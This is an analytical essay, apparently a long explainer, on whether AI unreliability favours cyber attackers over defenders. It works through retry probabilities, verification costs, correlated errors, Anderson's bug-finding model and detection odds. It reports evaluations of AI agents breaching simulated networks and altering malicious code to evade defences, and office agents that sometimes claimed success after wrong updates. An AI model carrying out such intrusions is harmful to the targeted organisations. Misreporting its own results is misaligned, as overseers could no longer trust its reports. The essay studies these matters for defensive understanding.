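# Why AI errors cost defenders more than attackers, and when they do not

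## What is the claim, and who makes it?

In computer security, the defender's dilemma is the idea that an attacker needs only one way into a system, while the defender has to guard every way in. Its most famous wording comes from outside computing. On 12 October 1984 the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The explosion killed five people but did not injure Thatcher. In a statement that morning, the IRA said it had been unlucky and added, "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always".

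Security writers now make the same point about networks, in nearly the same words. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, writes that defenders must secure "vast attack surfaces" (everything an outsider can reach and probe), while attackers "need only succeed once". Song (2025) says in the talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* that attackers need one working attack, while defenders must fix everything.

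The slogan leaves out the consequences of a failed attempt. The IRA spent two years planning the Brighton bombing. Investigators then matched a palm print on the hotel's registration card to Patrick Magee, and in June 1985 police arrested him and four other IRA members, which ended a plan to bomb seaside resorts that summer. Someone who breaks into computers can often fail and try again the same day. Being able to retry easily matters a great deal when the tool is an AI system that is often useful and sometimes wrong, because an attacker can discard the wrong answers while a defender may have to deal with their consequences. This is the basis for the claim that AI's errors cost defenders more than attackers, and that AI will therefore help attackers sooner.

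### A small example

Suppose a dental clinic lets patients look up their appointments on a web page. Each patient's page has a number in its address, and the software doesn't check who is requesting the page, so anyone who changes the number can read another patient's record. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. A ten-line script that tries each number and saves every record is an *exploit*, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. When the clinic's programmer adds the check, that change is a *patch*.

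The clinic also pays a company for a *security operations centre*, or SOC, a team that watches its systems, sorts the alerts and responds to break-ins. One evening a receptionist opens two hundred records to send reminders, and the SOC's software raises an alarm. The alarm is a *false positive*, a report of an attack or flaw where there is none. A week later a thief's script reads one record an hour and no alarm sounds. The missed theft is a *false negative*, a real attack or flaw that goes unreported.

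Suppose both sides use the same language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly picking a likely next word or piece of a word. The picking usually involves chance, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Ten requests to find the flaw in the clinic's page might produce seven answers that find nothing, two that describe a flaw that does not exist, and one that is right. The thief tries all three suggestions on the live page, sees within a minute which one opens a stranger's record, and is finished. The clinic's programmer can also ask ten times and test the suggestions, but then she has to write a patch that does not lock out real patients and keep looking for more flaws.

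### The argument, step by step

Written out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. An attacker can try again.
2. A failed try costs the attacker little.
3. One success is enough.
4. A defender has to handle every case: each flaw, each alert, each attack.
5. A defender's mistakes break systems that were working.
6. So the same error rate hurts a defender more than it hurts an attacker.

The argument's premises also apply to ordinary tools, which people have used to retry attacks for decades. With AI, the error rate is that of the model, and each attempt is also cheaper. Song put the cost of using a leading model to find a zero-day vulnerability (one the software's maker does not yet know about) at "a few dollars".

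The list also leaves unstated that retrying helps only people who can tell when a try has worked. The thief at the clinic can tell easily, because the record either appears or does not. Someone who can't tell is not obviously better off with ten answers, one of them right, than with a single doubtful answer.

### Retrying, and the worth of a single success

Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, gives the fullest step-by-step treatment in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Lohn gathered nine arguments from the literature favouring attackers and nine favouring defenders, then asked how better AI would strengthen or weaken each. The entry "Attackers Only Need One Success" describes an attacker who runs one campaign after another. In each campaign the attacker must get past the whole set of defences, but for many goals one successful campaign is enough. If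 AI lets attackers run more campaigns in the same time, defenders must stop a larger share of them to keep the number of break-ins from rising. A hundred campaigns with a 1 per cent chance of success each yield one break-in on average. With a thousand campaigns, the defender must reduce that chance to 0.1 per cent to keep the same average.

Lohn then imagines a weak AI agent attacking and a strong one defending (an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps). The defending agent finds and closes off a million vulnerabilities and attack techniques, while the attacking agent finds only a thousand. If any one of the thousand lies outside the million, the attacker has a way in. If the million made up 99.9 per cent of everything there was to find, and the attacking agent found its thousand at random, the chance that at least one fell outside the million would still be 1 − 0.999^1000,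 or about 63 per cent.

That figure depends entirely on the assumption of a random draw. Lohn also describes the opposite case, in which the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one finds and more. All thousand of the weaker agent's findings are then among the stronger agent's million, and the attacker cannot succeed without an equally capable agent. Much of the argument therefore depends on how far the findings of two AI systems overlap, which is an empirical question.

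The same entry lists exceptions. A failed attack does the attacker little harm unless it alerts the defender and exposes the attacker's techniques or equipment. An attacker with a deadline may lose to a defence that only causes delay, for instance until a crisis is over. A spy who wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed repeatedly as defenders find and expel the intruder. Some call this reversal of roles the intruder's dilemma.

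The essay *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* argues that AI's randomness helps attackers, and it treats the model's inconsistency as "a free search". Ten requests for a phishing message (an email that tricks its reader into handing over a password or money) give ten variants, and the sender needs one that fools one person for a few seconds. A human attacker can ask for twenty options, discard nineteen and touch up the best. On this view, variation itself helps an attacker, apart from the average quality of the answers, because the attacker can keep the best one.

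### What a mistake costs the defender

The other half of the argument concerns damage that defenders do to themselves. In "Defense Requires Reliability", Lohn points out that an organisation has to keep its systems running while it protects them, so it cannot restart them whenever a patch arrives, and the patch must not crash them. In 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many other sectors. Lohn thinks poor reliability probably matters less to attackers because, by the earlier premise, they need to succeed only once.

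AI is poorly suited to this setting as long as someone has to check its work. Lohn notes that even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, it could still be orders of magnitude less reliable than the components engineers normally certify for critical systems. In principle, AI could solve this problem by also testing updates before anyone installs them and predicting which ones will cause trouble. Lohn expects AI to improve the updates themselves only to a limited extent, because large companies with expert teams already write many of them.

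Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that failures harm defenders more than attackers. Attackers tolerate a higher error rate. False positives and false negatives both harm defenders, so making a tool raise more or fewer alarms does not solve the problem. Attackers can also prioritize scale, while defenders must prioritize reliability, which limits how widely defenders can let an error-prone system act on its own.

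*Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* describes how AI errors disrupt a security operations centre. An invented detail in an incident summary sends investigators after the wrong thing. An AI that acts without approval may disconnect the wrong computer and cause an outage itself. After enough of these errors, the team ignores the tool even when it is right. The essay proposes a standard of behaviour that is "bounded, testable, auditable, and safe", whoever or whatever makes the decision. It does not require perfect consistency, since human analysts also get tired, miss signals and disagree about the same alert.

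Part of that penalty has little to do with error rates. The essay's example is Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that lost its California permit after a pedestrian was seriously injured in 2023, even though accidents involving human drivers kill tens of thousands of people in the US each year. An analyst who isolates the wrong computer gets a review meeting, while an AI agent that makes the same mistake tends to be withdrawn. If so, some of the penalty on AI defence comes from people's lower tolerance for machine error, which could rise or fall without any change in the models. The essay acknowledges that this lower tolerance is partly reasonable, since automation repeats a mistake at scale.

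The essay relies on cases in which attackers managed with flawed AI. In a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup in early 2024, a fake video call had to be convincing only until someone authorised a transfer. In an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025, the model sometimes invented credentials. These cases support the premise that attackers can tolerate errors, but they do not show that errors hurt defenders more, because nobody gave the same model to a defender and measured the loss. The author expects the attackers' lead to be temporary because defenders control the sensors and records on their own networks, so they can check a model's suggestions, limit what it may do and undo its mistakes.

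### Three claims under one slogan

Writers on this subject often run three different claims together:

- Attack is easier than defence in general.
- AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders.
- AI's unreliability, in particular, helps attackers more than defenders.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) summarises the usual case in four points. Attackers need only one exploit, repairs are slow and expensive, attackers can accept failures and rerun attempts whose results vary, and defenders must put reliability and availability first. The paper studies contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, and offers its own results as a counterpoint. People made the first point about security long before language models existed, and slow repairs would be a problem even for a defender whose AI never made mistakes. Only the last two points bear directly on how much AI errors hurt each side.

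The first claim has credible support but no consensus. CNAS describes most modern software as "dense" with vulnerabilities, which typically makes it easier to find and exploit one than to patch them all. Lohn finds that scholars have argued for decades over whether attackers have the advantage, though they appear to lean towards thinking so.

The second claim can be true for reasons unrelated to mistakes. The experts Potter and colleagues surveyed also expected AI to favour attackers for some years. The researchers point to what they call equivalence classes, which are defensive abilities that serve attackers just as well. A system that finds flaws for a software company can also find them for a thief, and one that installs patches automatically could install malicious software. They also cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to put fixes in place. An AI that made no mistakes would still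 have abilities that serve both sides, and it would shorten the hospitals' delay only if hospitals could use it to put fixes in place faster.

It is possible to accept one of these claims and reject another, as CNAS's analysts do. They argue that attackers have long had the structural advantage, but that AI has on balance helped defenders so far because it is fast and can monitor very large networks. They name three developments that could reverse this. First, the most capable models may become too expensive for defenders to run across everything they own, while attackers pay to examine only a small part. Second, AI may become able to carry out whole attacks without human help. Third, and the only one about errors, persistent unreliability may favour attackers, who lose less when a system fails, especially if they do not mind collateral damage.

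The third claim is the one at issue here. It differs from the others in implying that the attacker's advantage would shrink if AI stopped making mistakes. If the advantage would not shrink, it came from something other than AI errors. The claim can be true even if AI helps defenders overall. For example, AI's speed might help a SOC more than it helps any intruder, while errors cancel part of that gain.

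### What "offence-defence balance" can measure

All three claims are about what scholars call the *offence-defence balance*, roughly the relative ease of attacking and defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the concept in 1978 to explain when states go to war. If technology favours the defender, he argued, both sides have less reason to strike first. A common rule of thumb for land warfare is that an invader needs about three times as many soldiers as the defender.

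According to Lohn, the same phrase covers several quantities in computing. It can mean money, though estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million. It can also mean the damage done, the leverage a small state gains by threatening a large one, or even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. One of these can change without the others, and Lohn concludes that a single overall balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable" to define. It is more useful to ask in which direction AI shifts each part.

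The answer may also depend on which defenders are meant. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that credible commentators argue for both sides, and that the optimists are often thinking of well-equipped companies. Most companies, according to the paper, run old software and have too few security staff. For the narrower question about errors, it also matters whether we measure security spending or damage. False alarms that swamp a SOC raise spending even in a year when no attacker gets in, while a single missed intrusion may cause all of the damage and barely affect the security budget.

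## How can the same error rate help an attacker and hurt a defender?

Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries, and no try affects another. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times running with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case it succeeds at least once, so the chance of at least one success in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k tries succeed is p multiplied by itself k times:

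pass^k = p^k

Both names come from the testing of AI models. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use pass@k to judge whether retries can rescue a task, and pass^k to judge whether an agent can reproduce its successes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. With a single try the two measures are equal, but they soon part:

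| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | Success in all 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

A 10% error rate hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one success in ten tries, but a defender who must get all ten right will fail about two times in three.

An attacker whose AI has a 5 per cent chance of getting in on each try has a 92 per cent chance of at least one break-in over fifty tries (1 − 0.95^50). A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts has only a 37 per cent chance of stopping a hundred in a row (0.99^100). To raise that chance to 99 per cent, it would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of attempts, cutting its misses from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

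The formulas are symmetric. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts, each attempt works 1 per cent of the time, and the defender's chance of stopping all 100 attempts (pass^100) is one minus the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 (pass@100). The imbalance arises because a single break-in is enough for the attacker to win, so a defender can't make up for one missed intrusion by catching the next ten. An attacker can make up for a worse model by trying more often. A 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/p tries, where p is the chance that each try works. That is 59 tries at 5 per cent and 299 at 1 per cent, so a model that succeeds one-fifth as often needs about five times as many tries.

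Defenders can use the attacker's formula too, by stacking defences. Lohn gives firewalls, antivirus software and anomaly detection as barriers an intruder has to get past, where a misstep at any one could foil the attack. Two filters that each stop 99 per cent of attempts, and whose misses are unrelated, let through one attempt in ten thousand, which gives the 99.99 per cent needed above. But each filter also blocks some legitimate work, and those mistakes add up: if each wrongly blocks 1 per cent of ordinary requests, the pair blocks about 2 per cent. Two filters built on the same model may also miss the same attacks, in which case the second adds little. (For the intruder, several barriers in a row are a pass^k problem, one of the cases in which attackers need reliability themselves.)

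### What a wrong answer costs

So far, a failed try has meant only a try that didn't work. But an AI searching for vulnerabilities can fail in two ways. It can find nothing, or it can report a flaw that isn't there, which someone then has to rule out.

Let c be the cost of one run of the model, p the chance that a run produces a true report, f the chance that it produces a false one, and v the cost of checking a report. The remaining runs produce nothing. Every run costs c, and a fraction p + f of runs also need a check, so the average run costs c + (p + f)v. True reports turn up once in every 1/p runs on average. Multiplying the two gives the cost of one true success:

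(c + (p + f)v) / p

This equals c/p + v(p + f)/p. The first term comes from the runs. The second comes from the checks and equals v divided by the tool's *precision*, the share of its reports that are true.

The dental clinic's model gave one true report, two false ones and seven blanks in ten requests, so p is 0.1 and f is 0.2. Suppose each request costs $2. The thief checks a report by loading a web page, which takes perhaps ten cents' worth of effort, so each working flaw costs $20.30, including 20 cents for checking the two false reports. If somebody instead had to check each report by reading code for an hour, at $100, each true flaw would cost $320, including $200 for checking the false reports.

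A cheap *verifier*, meaning any check that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, therefore makes false reports nearly harmless. It doesn't help with the blanks, which cost both parties the same $20 in runs for each success. The runs themselves have to be cheap to keep that cost low.

The verifier also has to be accurate. If it wrongly accepts one false report in ten, then for every hundred runs it accepts ten true reports and two false ones, so one accepted report in six is wrong. An attacker with six supposed ways into a system would hardly be affected if one failed, but a programmer who installed six accepted patches could expect one of them to be bad.

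### Who has a cheap check

Attackers can very often tell whether an attempt has worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why attacking suits repeated attempts. An intruder sees at once that a restricted record has opened, and a codebreaker sees that the text has become readable. The researchers tested an agent on capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver proves success by handing in a hidden string. When they raised the number of separate attempts from one to ten, the share of puzzles solved rose significantly, though by less with each extra attempt. They also tried improving the agent between attempts, using only feedback from the puzzles. With eight hours of computing on one advanced chip, an attacker could raise the agent's score on one set of puzzles by more than 40 per cent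 over its starting level.

Wei and colleagues describe cybersecurity tasks as inherently having perfect verifiers. That is true of their puzzles, where a submitted string either matches the answer or does not, and of many break-ins, but it is much less true of defensive work.

But defenders can use an easy check too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic did so when looking for memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects such an access as it happens, so an invented flaw produces no crash and is discarded. The team sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and every one proved true.

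With checks that cheap, the first part of the formula accounts for most of the cost. The team ran Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000, an average of under $20 a run. The most serious find was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the team points out that nobody could have picked that run in advance. If only the remote crash counts as a success, it cost the whole $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about forty, the average cost was roughly $500 each.

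So how easily a flaw can be checked depends more on the kind of flaw than on who is looking for it. The clinic's programmer can check a report as easily as the thief can, and her work gets harder only when she has to patch the flaw. A crash can show that a flaw is real, but a patched program that does not crash may still fail to do everything its users need. An alert in a security operations centre is even harder to check, because an analyst may have to investigate before anyone knows whether it was true, and because real attacks are rare among the events the software examines.

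*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on work of that second kind. The researchers gave AI agents 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking, processing a refund or granting an employee access to an application. A program then compared the final database with the correct one, so an agent failed if it left something out or changed something it should not have. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes. On average, about a tenth of each model's failures were wrong updates, such as changing the wrong record or setting the wrong status, and the agent sometimes reported success. The researchers could catch these errors because they had written down the correct result for every task beforehand, which a firm that asks an agent to tidy up its access permissions usually hasn't done.

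### Errors that repeat themselves

The figure of 92 per cent for fifty tries is right only if the tries are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the attacker's AI can never breach half of all targets, and breaches the other half 10 per cent of the time. The average chance per try is still 5 per cent. But fifty tries on one target, picked at random, succeed only about 50 per cent of the time, because they almost always breach a weak target (1 − 0.9^50 is over 99 per cent) and never breach a strong one.

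One try on each of fifty different targets does give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, because each new target is a fresh draw. The independent formula therefore suits an *opportunistic attack*, which goes after whichever of many targets proves weak. A criminal gang looking for anyone who will pay a ransom, for example, can roughly estimate its chances from the average success rate. The formula can badly overstate the chances of a *targeted attack* on one chosen victim, such as a spy's attempt to get the files of one particular ministry.

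When the chance of success varies from target to target, using the average in the formulas overstates the chance of at least one success and understates the chance of an unbroken run. Milletarì and Kundu warn against this and recommend calculating the measure for each task before averaging. The corrected figure can be better for the defender. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks because it always blocks 99 out of a hundred methods and never blocks the last. If an attacker picks one method at random and uses it a hundred times, the defence holds 99 per cent of the time, not the 37 per cent that the average would suggest. But an attacker who tries each of the hundred methods once is certain to get through.

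How independent are the tries of a real AI agent? *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs of one task diverge early, often within the first few per cent of the text, and that these small differences grow into different strategies. One might expect the outcomes to vary as freely. Li and colleagues' results show that they don't. They ran every task twenty times with each model. The last row below shows what independent tries would give:

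| Model | Success on a single try | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71% | 46% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 94% | 13% |
| Independent tries at 58% | 58% | over 99.99% | 0.002% |

Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of the 507 tasks on all twenty tries and never solved another 106. For these tasks, more than two-thirds of the total, the researchers would have learned nearly as much from one try as from twenty.

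The second and third rows matter more for attack and defence. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, and Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model, have almost the same error rate, but Astra's errors are concentrated in tasks it always fails, while Kimi-K3's are spread thinly over nearly all the tasks. Kimi-K3 would therefore be much better for somebody who can try twenty times and recognise a success, and Astra for somebody who needs the job done properly every time. The tasks were refunds and bookings, so the numbers don't carry over to security. But they do show that you can't tell much from an error rate alone about which side a model will suit, because it leaves out how the errors are distributed.

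Milletarì and Kundu found a related pattern when they compared an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a version further trained on this kind of office task. The training raised the success rate on a single try from about 52 to 61 per cent. With five tries per task the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it had almost disappeared. The training had apparently made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes, which helps a user who gets only one try but adds almost nothing for a user who gets twenty.

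Whether an attacker can take twenty tries depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy from targets that keep track of earlier attempts. The first kind includes a program file on the attacker's own computer or a stolen list of scrambled passwords, where every attempt starts from the same place and nobody else sees it. The second kind includes a login page that locks the account after several wrong guesses. For this kind, Wei and colleagues set the number of separate attempts at one and expect the attacker to practise elsewhere first. That is a little strict, since an intruder can often come back from another address or with another account. Still, the distinction means that the retries without penalty in the simple argument are mostly available during the preparation of an attack, before the defender has had a chance to notice a failure.

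### Paddy and Brian

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used a similar calculation to argue that attack is easier than defence. He supposed that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours, which means that a tester would need a billion hours, on average, to run into any particular bug.

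Paddy works for the IRA and wants the names of the British Army's informers in Belfast, which are stored on an army computer. He has a day job, so he has only 1,000 hours a year for testing. Brian's job is to stop him by learning of each bug before Paddy does. Brian has the full source code and dozens of PhDs. He also controls the commercial laboratories that evaluate software, and allied governments share what they know with him. Together, these give him the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

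In Anderson's example, Paddy, the attacker, finds one bug in a year, while Brian, the defender, finds 100,000, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that Paddy's bug is among Brian's. Brian will find it after ten years, but by then Paddy will have found nine more, and Brian is unlikely to know them all. Meanwhile, Brian has sent Microsoft so many bug reports that it automatically discards his emails.

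The figures for Brian contain an error. With a million bugs that each take a billion hours to appear, a bug appears every 1,000 hours on average. Paddy's 1,000 hours therefore do yield one bug, but Brian's 10 million hours yield 10,000, a tenth of the printed number. That is 1 per cent of the million bugs, while the paper gives 10 per cent. The printed figures would fit 100 million hours of testing, so a zero was probably dropped. Cybersecurity Wiki's *Why Information Security is Hard*, a summary of the paper on a Harvard website, repeats both numbers.

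The corrected figures make Anderson's point stronger. Brian works ten thousand times as many hours as Paddy, yet after a year he has a 1 per cent chance of knowing the one bug that matters. After ten years the chance is about 10 per cent, since 1 − e^(−0.1) is 0.095. By then Paddy has about ten bugs, and Brian probably doesn't know nine of them. For a 99 per cent chance of finding a given bug, Brian would need 4.6 billion hours, or 460 years at his present rate.

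Nobody in Anderson's example makes a mistake, however. Brian's reports are all true, but he has too few of them compared with what there is to find. The example therefore supports the old claim that attack is easier than defence, not the claim that errors hurt defenders more. If an AI made Brian's testers perfectly accurate but no faster, Paddy would be as well off as before.

Anderson considered three ways the defender might escape this problem. The first is that perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security. That leaves 10,000, and Paddy now needs 100 volunteers to find one in a year, or has to trade information with other people who want to break in. Anderson thought this made only a slight difference, because the chance that Brian knows any given bug is still 1 per cent. That chance depends only on Brian's hours and on how hard the bug is to find.

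One fix might also remove many bugs. If half of the security bugs are stack overflows, in which data overruns the space the program set aside for it, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might remove them all at once. Brian wouldn't have to find these bugs one by one, so the ratio of his hours to Paddy's would no longer matter for them.

The last remedy is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find its bugs. Anderson did not expect this soon, because it would make applications harder to write, and companies like Microsoft depend on the goodwill of the people who write them. In his model, though, it would have a large effect. Suppose the critical part had just ten bugs, each as hard to find as before. In ten years of testing, Paddy would have one chance in 10,000 of finding any of them. Brian would probably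 have found one at most, but that would hardly matter because Paddy would be so unlikely to find any. The attacker's advantage in this example comes from the number of flaws, as Anderson recognised when he made his conclusion depend on there being "enough different security vulnerabilities to do statistics".

Real bugs also differ in how hard they are to find, which favours Brian at first. Brian will almost certainly find a bug that turns up once in a million hours of testing within the year, while Paddy has one chance in a thousand of seeing it. Brian will therefore already have dealt with the bugs Paddy would find most easily. According to the summary in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) argue in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* that testing a large system quickly brings diminishing returns once the easy bugs are gone. A great many obscure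 bugs remain, and the story of Paddy and Brian fits those fairly well.

Brian's access to the source code also matters. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010) modelled the search for bugs as an asymmetric race between people who want to improve a program and people who want to exploit it. Keeping the code secret makes errors harder to find, while publishing it brings in more people to look, so neither choice obviously helps the defender.

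### Do the two sides find the same flaws?

Anderson's example depends entirely on the assumption that Paddy and Brian search at random, so that Brian's success is no indication of whether he has found Paddy's bug. Lohn's contest of a million findings against a thousand depends on the same assumption. The weaker agent has a 63 per cent chance of finding a way in only if the search is random. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the defender would have to cover 99.999 per cent of all weaknesses instead of 99.9, missing only about ten in a million.

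In Lohn's opposite case, where the stronger agent already knows everything the weaker one finds, the attacker's chance is zero. Most real cases presumably lie in between, with some overlap that lowers the attacker's chance. If 950 of the attacker's thousand findings are ones that any strong agent would make, and only the other 50 are random draws, the chance falls from 63 per cent to about 5. Lohn adds that a campaign may need several of these weaknesses together, so a failed attempt could reveal methods the attacker wanted to keep secret.

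There is some evidence that searches by a single model overlap a good deal. Carlini and colleagues assign each copy of the model a different file because the copies might otherwise find the same bug hundreds of times. This overlap makes it harder to cover a whole program, but it helps a defender who runs the model before the attacker does, since the bugs it finds repeatedly are the ones an attacker with the same model would be most likely to find.

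Different models overlap less in the tasks they fail. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 had the best average score but failed 106 tasks in all twenty tries. Kimi-K3 averaged nine points lower, yet there were only 31 tasks it never solved. It therefore solved, at least once, at least 75 of the tasks that Opus 5 never did. An attacker who can choose among several models and needs only one to succeed would benefit from this difference, though these were office tasks and the result may not hold for software flaws.

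The overlap may be smallest when one side has a new kind of tool and the other does not. Carlini and colleagues' model found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, that dated from a 2010 change to its code. Since then, people had reviewed the code and automatic testing tools had fed the program millions of random video files, but neither had found the flaw. A defender who relied on those older methods, however diligently, would have had no protection against an attacker who got the new model first. This example doesn't show what happens once both sides have the model and both search harder.

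## When does an attacker need reliability too?

*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) describes a counterpart to the defender's dilemma, which it calls the intruder's dilemma. A defender can start responding after detecting only one sign of an intruder, such as a login at an odd hour or an unfamiliar program on a server. Even one compromised computer gives off several kinds of sign, and an intruder who spreads to more computers leaves more of them, which makes detection more likely. Inside the victim's network, pass@k therefore applies to the defender instead of the attacker, because the defender has many chances and needs one success. Pass^k applies to the intruder, who has to go unnoticed every time.

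Some practitioners say that the defender's dilemma describes only the moment of entry. Bianco (2021) said in the talk *Five Lies and a Truth* that "Attacks are not single events". An exploit gives the attacker a foothold, but the attacker still has to reach whatever they came for. Securosis' *Force Attacker Perfection* compares the intruder to the thieves in a heist film, who have to get past obstacles on the way in, while inside and on the way out. Bianco also recommends decoys, such as fake files and accounts that no employee has a reason to open. An AI agent that tries everything it comes across would presumably touch them sooner than a careful human.

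*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three employees of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, gives the best-known version of the sequence and calls it the kill chain, a military term. An intruder researches the target, packs an exploit together with a remote-control program, delivers the package (by email, say) and gets it to run. The intruder then installs the remote-control program, opens a channel to an outside server, and only then starts to copy or destroy anything. Stopping any one of these seven steps stops the intrusion.

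Hutchins and colleagues add that defenders can learn from a failed attempt. In their example, one group tries three times over seven months to break into the same network. In December the defenders block the delivery, analyse the package and find an exploit nobody had seen before. In March the group changes the packaging and the delivery but keeps the exploit, and another defence stops it. By June the defenders have measures in place along most of the chain. Intruders have to reuse tools to keep their costs down, so each attempt makes the next one easier to recognise, and the researchers conclude that such attackers have no inherent advantage.

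That conclusion depends on new tools being hard to make. An AI that easily rewrites its tools for each attempt would give defenders less to recognise. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated company networks, and some already altered their malicious code to get past a computer's defences.

Some attacks also have only one step. The thief at the dental clinic got the record by changing a number in a web address. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read other users' private information on many websites. Those sites were built to let people fetch their own data from the same servers, so attackers faced few other barriers.

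### Five steps in a row

Suppose an intrusion takes five steps and the attacker's AI gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. With one try per step, the intrusion succeeds 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5). If the AI can try each step three times, each step succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2^3) and the intrusion 96 per cent of the time (0.992^5). A long sequence of steps therefore does little to stop an attacker who can retry freely.

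If the defenders have a 30 per cent chance of noticing the intruder at each step, whether or not the step succeeds, they will notice 83 per cent of intruders over five steps (1 − 0.7^5). With three tries per step, the attacker has a 96 per cent chance of completing all five steps but only a 16 per cent chance of doing so unnoticed (0.96 × 0.17), because retrying a failed step doesn't remove the traces the intruder has already left.

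Researchers often test AI agents on much longer sequences. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one such test, The Last Ones, in which an agent must steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from computer to computer. If an agent had an 80 per cent chance of getting each step right on any try, it would finish fewer than one run in a thousand with one try per step, but 77 per cent of runs with up to three tries per step.

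AI agents now complete attacks of this length. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart published results from a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about twenty hours. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a few closed models are no longer the only AI systems that can break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on weakly defended simulated networks. It warned that they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports. In such a test, a model can retry without consequence. *AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026, found that results varied widely from run to run, that agents struggled with long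 chains of steps after the break-in, and that they left warning signs when the target had defences. It concluded that they were still "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Newer models may do better, but success on an unmonitored network can't show how often an agent would be detected on a monitored one.

### Success before detection

A small extension of the earlier formula shows how much being watched matters. Let p be the chance that a try works and d the chance that the defender catches a failed try, which ends the campaign. If a try fails and nobody catches it, the attacker is back at the start and can try again. Call the chance of succeeding before detection S. The attacker either succeeds at once, with probability p, or fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and then has the same chance S as before:

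S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d − pd)

If d is zero, S is 1, and an attacker with enough time always gets in. When p and d are both small, S is close to p/(p + d), so it depends mainly on the ratio of p to d. An attacker who is as likely to succeed as to be caught on each try has roughly even odds of getting in.

| Chance that a failed try is caught | AI that succeeds on 5% of tries | AI that succeeds on 50% of tries |
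|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 20% | 21% | 83% |

When defenders catch 1 per cent of failures, an attacker's AI that is wrong 95 per cent of the time does nearly as well as one that is wrong half the time. When they catch 20 per cent, the more reliable AI is four times as likely to get in. The less reliable one averages about four tries before it either gets in or is caught, far fewer than the 59 it would need for a 95 per cent chance of success. Attackers can no longer rely on retries once a failure is about as likely to expose them as a try is to succeed.

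The difference is much larger when an attack requires several steps in a row. If five steps must all succeed before detection, the weaker AI manages this in 42 per cent of campaigns when d is 1 per cent, and in about one in 2,500 when d is 20 per cent.

These figures assume independent tries. An agent that keeps failing at a step it cannot do will fare worse, since each failure gives the defender another chance to catch it. Attackers who first practise on a copy of the victim's software will fare better, because their p will be well above 5 per cent when they attack.

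### Many attackers, many layers

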